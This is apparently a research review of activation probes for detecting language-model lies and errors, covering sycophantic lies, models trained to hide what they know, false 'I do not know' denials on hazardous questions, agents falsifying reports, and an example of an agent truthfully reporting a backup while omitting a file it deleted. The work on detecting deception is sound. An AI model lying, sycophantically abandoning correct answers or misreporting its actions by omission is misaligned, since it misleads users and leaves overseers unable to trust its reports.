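A second detector could also help, but only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag about 115 responses, and 78 percent of those would be lies. A truth probe with its sign reversed would add nothing, because it makes the same mistakes as the original.

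## Does detecting a lie need a different detector from detecting an error?

When a model lies, its activations must mark the statement as false, but there may be no such mark when it makes an error. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* explains that the model itself determines whether to answer or decline, so its activations must encode that decision. Whether the answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent that.

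Some errors differ from lies in how a model represents them, since it may represent a wrong guess as unknown. An error detector should flag such a guess, while a lie detector should ignore it.

### Do truth probes recognise lies?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They used five kinds of statement:

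- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong).

In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on any one of these types of statement worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

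The probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user with impressive qualifications had named an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model replaced its original answer with the user's. In the honest examples, the user named the answer that the model had given originally. The model's reply agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement.

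Some of these replies may not be lies. It can be sensible to change your mind when a physics professor gives a different answer, and the model switched less often when it had been more confident. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to a model's first answers, froze it, and tracked its scores after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores moved with the answer the model kept. If the same happens with sycophantic answers, a truth probe that fails to flag them may be reading the model correctly.

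A probe trained on sycophantic lies detected new ones almost perfectly, so the activations do contain information about them. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. The failure to transfer therefore shows that training on one kind of statement doesn't find a general direction, not that none exists.

Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 (70 billion parameters) and 0.59 (8 billion). Ying and colleagues suggest that this change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes sycophancy. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only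 when they constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

### What the angle between two probes can hide

The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes predicted only moderately well whether one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). Ying and colleagues got a nearly perfect prediction (R² = 0.98) from a version that gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary more:

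cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along one dimension and 0.01 along another, and the probes' weights are (1, 10) and (1, −10). The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, so the probes look like opposites. The weighted version is +0.98, because the activations hardly vary along the dimension where the probes disagree.

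The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so it unsurprisingly predicts how similarly they perform. We also can't use it to predict whether a detector will work on a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on the test data. But the example is a good reason to be careful with ordinary angles, including the angle between "is true" and "is false" directions.

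Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B as it answered factual questions, and compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent on average, while a general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the odds even more than the general one did. Because the test was factual and the results favoured directions from factual data, they may not mean that specific directions steer better in general.

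### False, or not what the user asked for?

The same probes also scored about 0.55 on a dataset in which the user expects falsehoods. Ying and colleagues put ordinary true and false statements after a prompt asking the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the true statements as lies because these went against the user's request.

If a lie is a statement that the model represents as false, those labels are reversed. But they help distinguish two kinds of probe that would both be perfect on ordinary statements, where users expect the truth. On this test, a probe that responded only to truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that responded only to whether a reply was what the user asked for would have an AUROC of 1. A result of 0.55 suggests that the probes respond partly to each, or that the prompt weakened the signal they had learned.

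The probe trained on everything ranks true statements above false ones in ordinary contexts and below them after the "dishonest" prompt. A direction for truth alone could not do this, so the probe must combine truth with the request, much as the polarity-sensitive direction combines truth with "not". It may be a general detector of replies that depart from what the user wanted.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested more directly whether a probe confuses obedience with truth. They asked simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The right answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracked obedience rather than truth would rank the wrong answer as more truthful.

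They also had models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, and counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In one test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading only the prompt. In another, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama-3.3-70B:

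| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, without a conversation | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, stated in a conversation | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Activations at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
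| Simple facts in a conversation, plus true answers that disobey | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added yes–no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer to the training data, and labelled the right answer as true even though it broke the instruction. They designed this data to separate truth from obedience, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The result with the characters is stronger evidence, because the probe saw no characters in training. It suggests that the model has a truth signal that doesn't depend on what the user asked for, at least for simple questions.

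The "Did you lie?" probe did badly when both answers followed the character's prompt, perhaps because the question elicits the character's view. By that view, a flat-earther who says the Earth is round would be lying. In Gemma 4 31B, this probe passed the obedience test almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 with the characters, so obedience can't be the whole explanation.

When a model playing a dishonest character makes a true statement, Ying and colleagues label the statement a lie, while von Klinski and colleagues label it honest. The second label makes sense if the aim is to protect users from false content, but a detector built on it would probably also flag a character's false lines in a story the user requested.

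### Probes for deceptive intent

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception more broadly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes its training data as factual statements, each with the end left out, paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. Because the same statements appear with both instructions, the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations and can't learn to recognise falsehood from the statements themselves.

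Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the lies in a role-play test.

Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on models trained to hide something. One model, for example, treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. A model trained to say something false might have learned to produce the statement without representing it as false. The researchers therefore used models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only replies in which the reasoning showed that the model had the information it was hiding.

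The probe for deceptive instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.52 on these trained lies (chance is 0.5). A probe that reads the activations at the answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the threshold. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the way the replies were selected favoured it.

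Training may not be the main reason the first probe failed. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, that probe was still at chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. Denying knowledge of a user's gender may be too different from the lies the first probe learned from.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found similar differences between kinds of lie. They trained a linear probe on honest and deceptive replies and tested it in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies by open models. For comparison, they trained another probe on part of each set, using activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" These are the AUROCs:

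| What the model lies about | General probe, early layer | General probe, later layer | Probe trained on the same set, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is, such as human or AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

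More complicated probes did no better on average, including one that could draw curved boundaries and one that separates truth from polarity. The last column shows that the activations distinguish lies from honest replies in each set, but the feature that distinguishes them may differ between sets.

Some labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the dataset of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to hazardous questions. Its answers differed from the official ones in 34 percent of the examples labelled as lies, so some of those "lies" may be correct answers.

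If lies differ this much, separate probes for each kind may work better than one general probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions used in training explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. The best general probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is biased upward because it comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results.

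A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many lies when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent at a threshold that flagged 1 percent. The agents were Gemini models, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe can therefore show that GLM-4.7-Flash represents the text as deceptive, but not what the Gemini agents represented as false.

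Probes for deceptive intent can also flag text that isn't deceptive. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions in Mistral-7B gave low honesty scores to stories requested by users and to correct answers about code and arithmetic. Adding stories to the training data as honest examples stopped most false alarms on fiction but didn't help with code or reasoning. The probe seems to have learned to distinguish recalling familiar facts from everything else.

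### When the lie is "I do not know"

In one Liars' Bench set, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that an honest denial can use exactly the same words. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know it.

General probes rank most of these lies as more honest than the honest replies, possibly because of the wording. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials, while most honest replies are not. Flagging every denial as a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916, so treating every denial as honest would give about 0.08, close to the 0.12 that the benchmark's own probe scored.

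Al Zami and colleagues looked for a signal of lying that doesn't depend on the words. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question, so it was a lie after the first set and honest after the second, and computed the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in a fourth. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95 percent of the time, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

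To catch this kind of lie, a detector has to determine whether the model has an answer at all, as an error detector must when a model guesses. Reading whether the model represents a fact about the world as true or false doesn't help much.

### Can a probe find a model's own errors?

Most truth probes learn from false statements that a person or a program made up. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested how much harder it is to detect a model's own mistakes. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and added two harder datasets:

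- For plausible falsehoods, they used wrong values that made a sentence nearly as probable for the model as the true one, or more probable.
- For the model's own answers, they asked it trivia questions ten times each, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers.

In Llama 2 7B, probe accuracy at layer 16 was 83 percent on the original statements, 77 percent on the plausible ones and 59 percent on the model's own answers. Each figure comes from a probe trained and tested on the same kind of statement. Moving the threshold did not improve accuracy on the model's own answers.

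The drop to 59 percent comes partly from how the questions were chosen, not only from the change in who wrote the statements. Servedio and colleagues kept questions that the model got right about half the time, which excluded both facts it knew well and mistakes it made consistently. The test therefore measures how well a probe separates right from wrong answers when the model is unsure. Consistent mistakes could be even harder to detect, since the model may represent them as true.

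Probes often look better when a test mixes easy and hard questions, because they can predict errors by recognising the hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, after controlling for difficulty, activations early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions. Those activations could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which is better evidence that they reflect the answer itself.

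*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that adding activations to simple features of the prompt did not clearly improve predictions of correctness. Predictions improved by 2.4 percentage points overall and worsened by 2.5 points on obscure questions, both within the noise. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of a model's visible answer predicted errors at least as well as probes did. A probe that detects hard questions or hesitant wording can still be useful, but its success isn't evidence that the model represents its answer as false.

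The same paper tested when a model has hidden information about a wrong answer. The model judged claims about where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own verdict scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the verdict 0.54. The probe found little when the model had not worked out the right answer.

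*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its correctness probe detected near misses more reliably than errors caused by gaps in the model's abilities, which are the errors the model is least able to correct by itself.

### Comparing four designs

The table shows what each design should do if it works as intended:

| Design | Catches | Misses or confuses | Training data |
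|---|---|---|---|
| One truth score | Lies about facts the model knows, and slips it represents as false once written | Misses misconceptions, and may score guesses as true | True and false statements, both affirmative and negated, with some true answers that break an instruction |
| Separate falsehood probe | The same lies and slips, with fewer false alarms on guesses | Misses misconceptions and guesses | The same, plus statements the model can't judge, labelled "not false" |
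| Three-way probe | The same lies and slips, plus guesses, which it labels "neither" | Misses misconceptions and false claims not to know | The same, with "neither" as a class of its own and familiar names in some of its examples |
| Probe for deceptive intent | Lies, and true statements meant to mislead | Misses errors, and may flag fiction and role-play | Honest and deceptive replies with many different motives, plus fiction and reasoning as honest examples |

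Researchers have tested truth scores and intent probes on lies. The benchmarks by Moustafa and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues, and von Klinski and colleagues don't include a three-way probe or a separate falsehood probe, so the entries for those two designs are predictions based on their results on simple statements.

The separate falsehood probe is useful mainly for detecting lies, because it should not fire when the model guesses. That is a disadvantage for detecting errors, where a three-way probe would be better because it labels guesses as guesses. None of the four designs would catch a misconception that the model represents as true. Catching one requires an outside source, such as a search engine or a person who knows the subject.

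An intent probe could catch a lie that the other three miss. For example, an agent that deleted a file by mistake might truthfully report that the backup completed but leave out the deletion. Every sentence in the report is true, so a probe for truth or falsehood would not flag it. But an intent probe would need training examples of omission, and the instructions to be dishonest in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training data contain none.

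To compare the detector designs fairly, researchers would have to run them on the same replies. As in the MASK benchmark, they could ask about the same facts in neutral terms and under pressure, but repeat the neutral questions several times. Wrong answers that contradict a stable neutral answer would be likely lies, wrong answers that never change would be misconceptions, and answers that vary between attempts would be guesses. Researchers could add requested fiction and true answers given against instructions as controls, then measure how often each design flags each group to see which detector suits which task.
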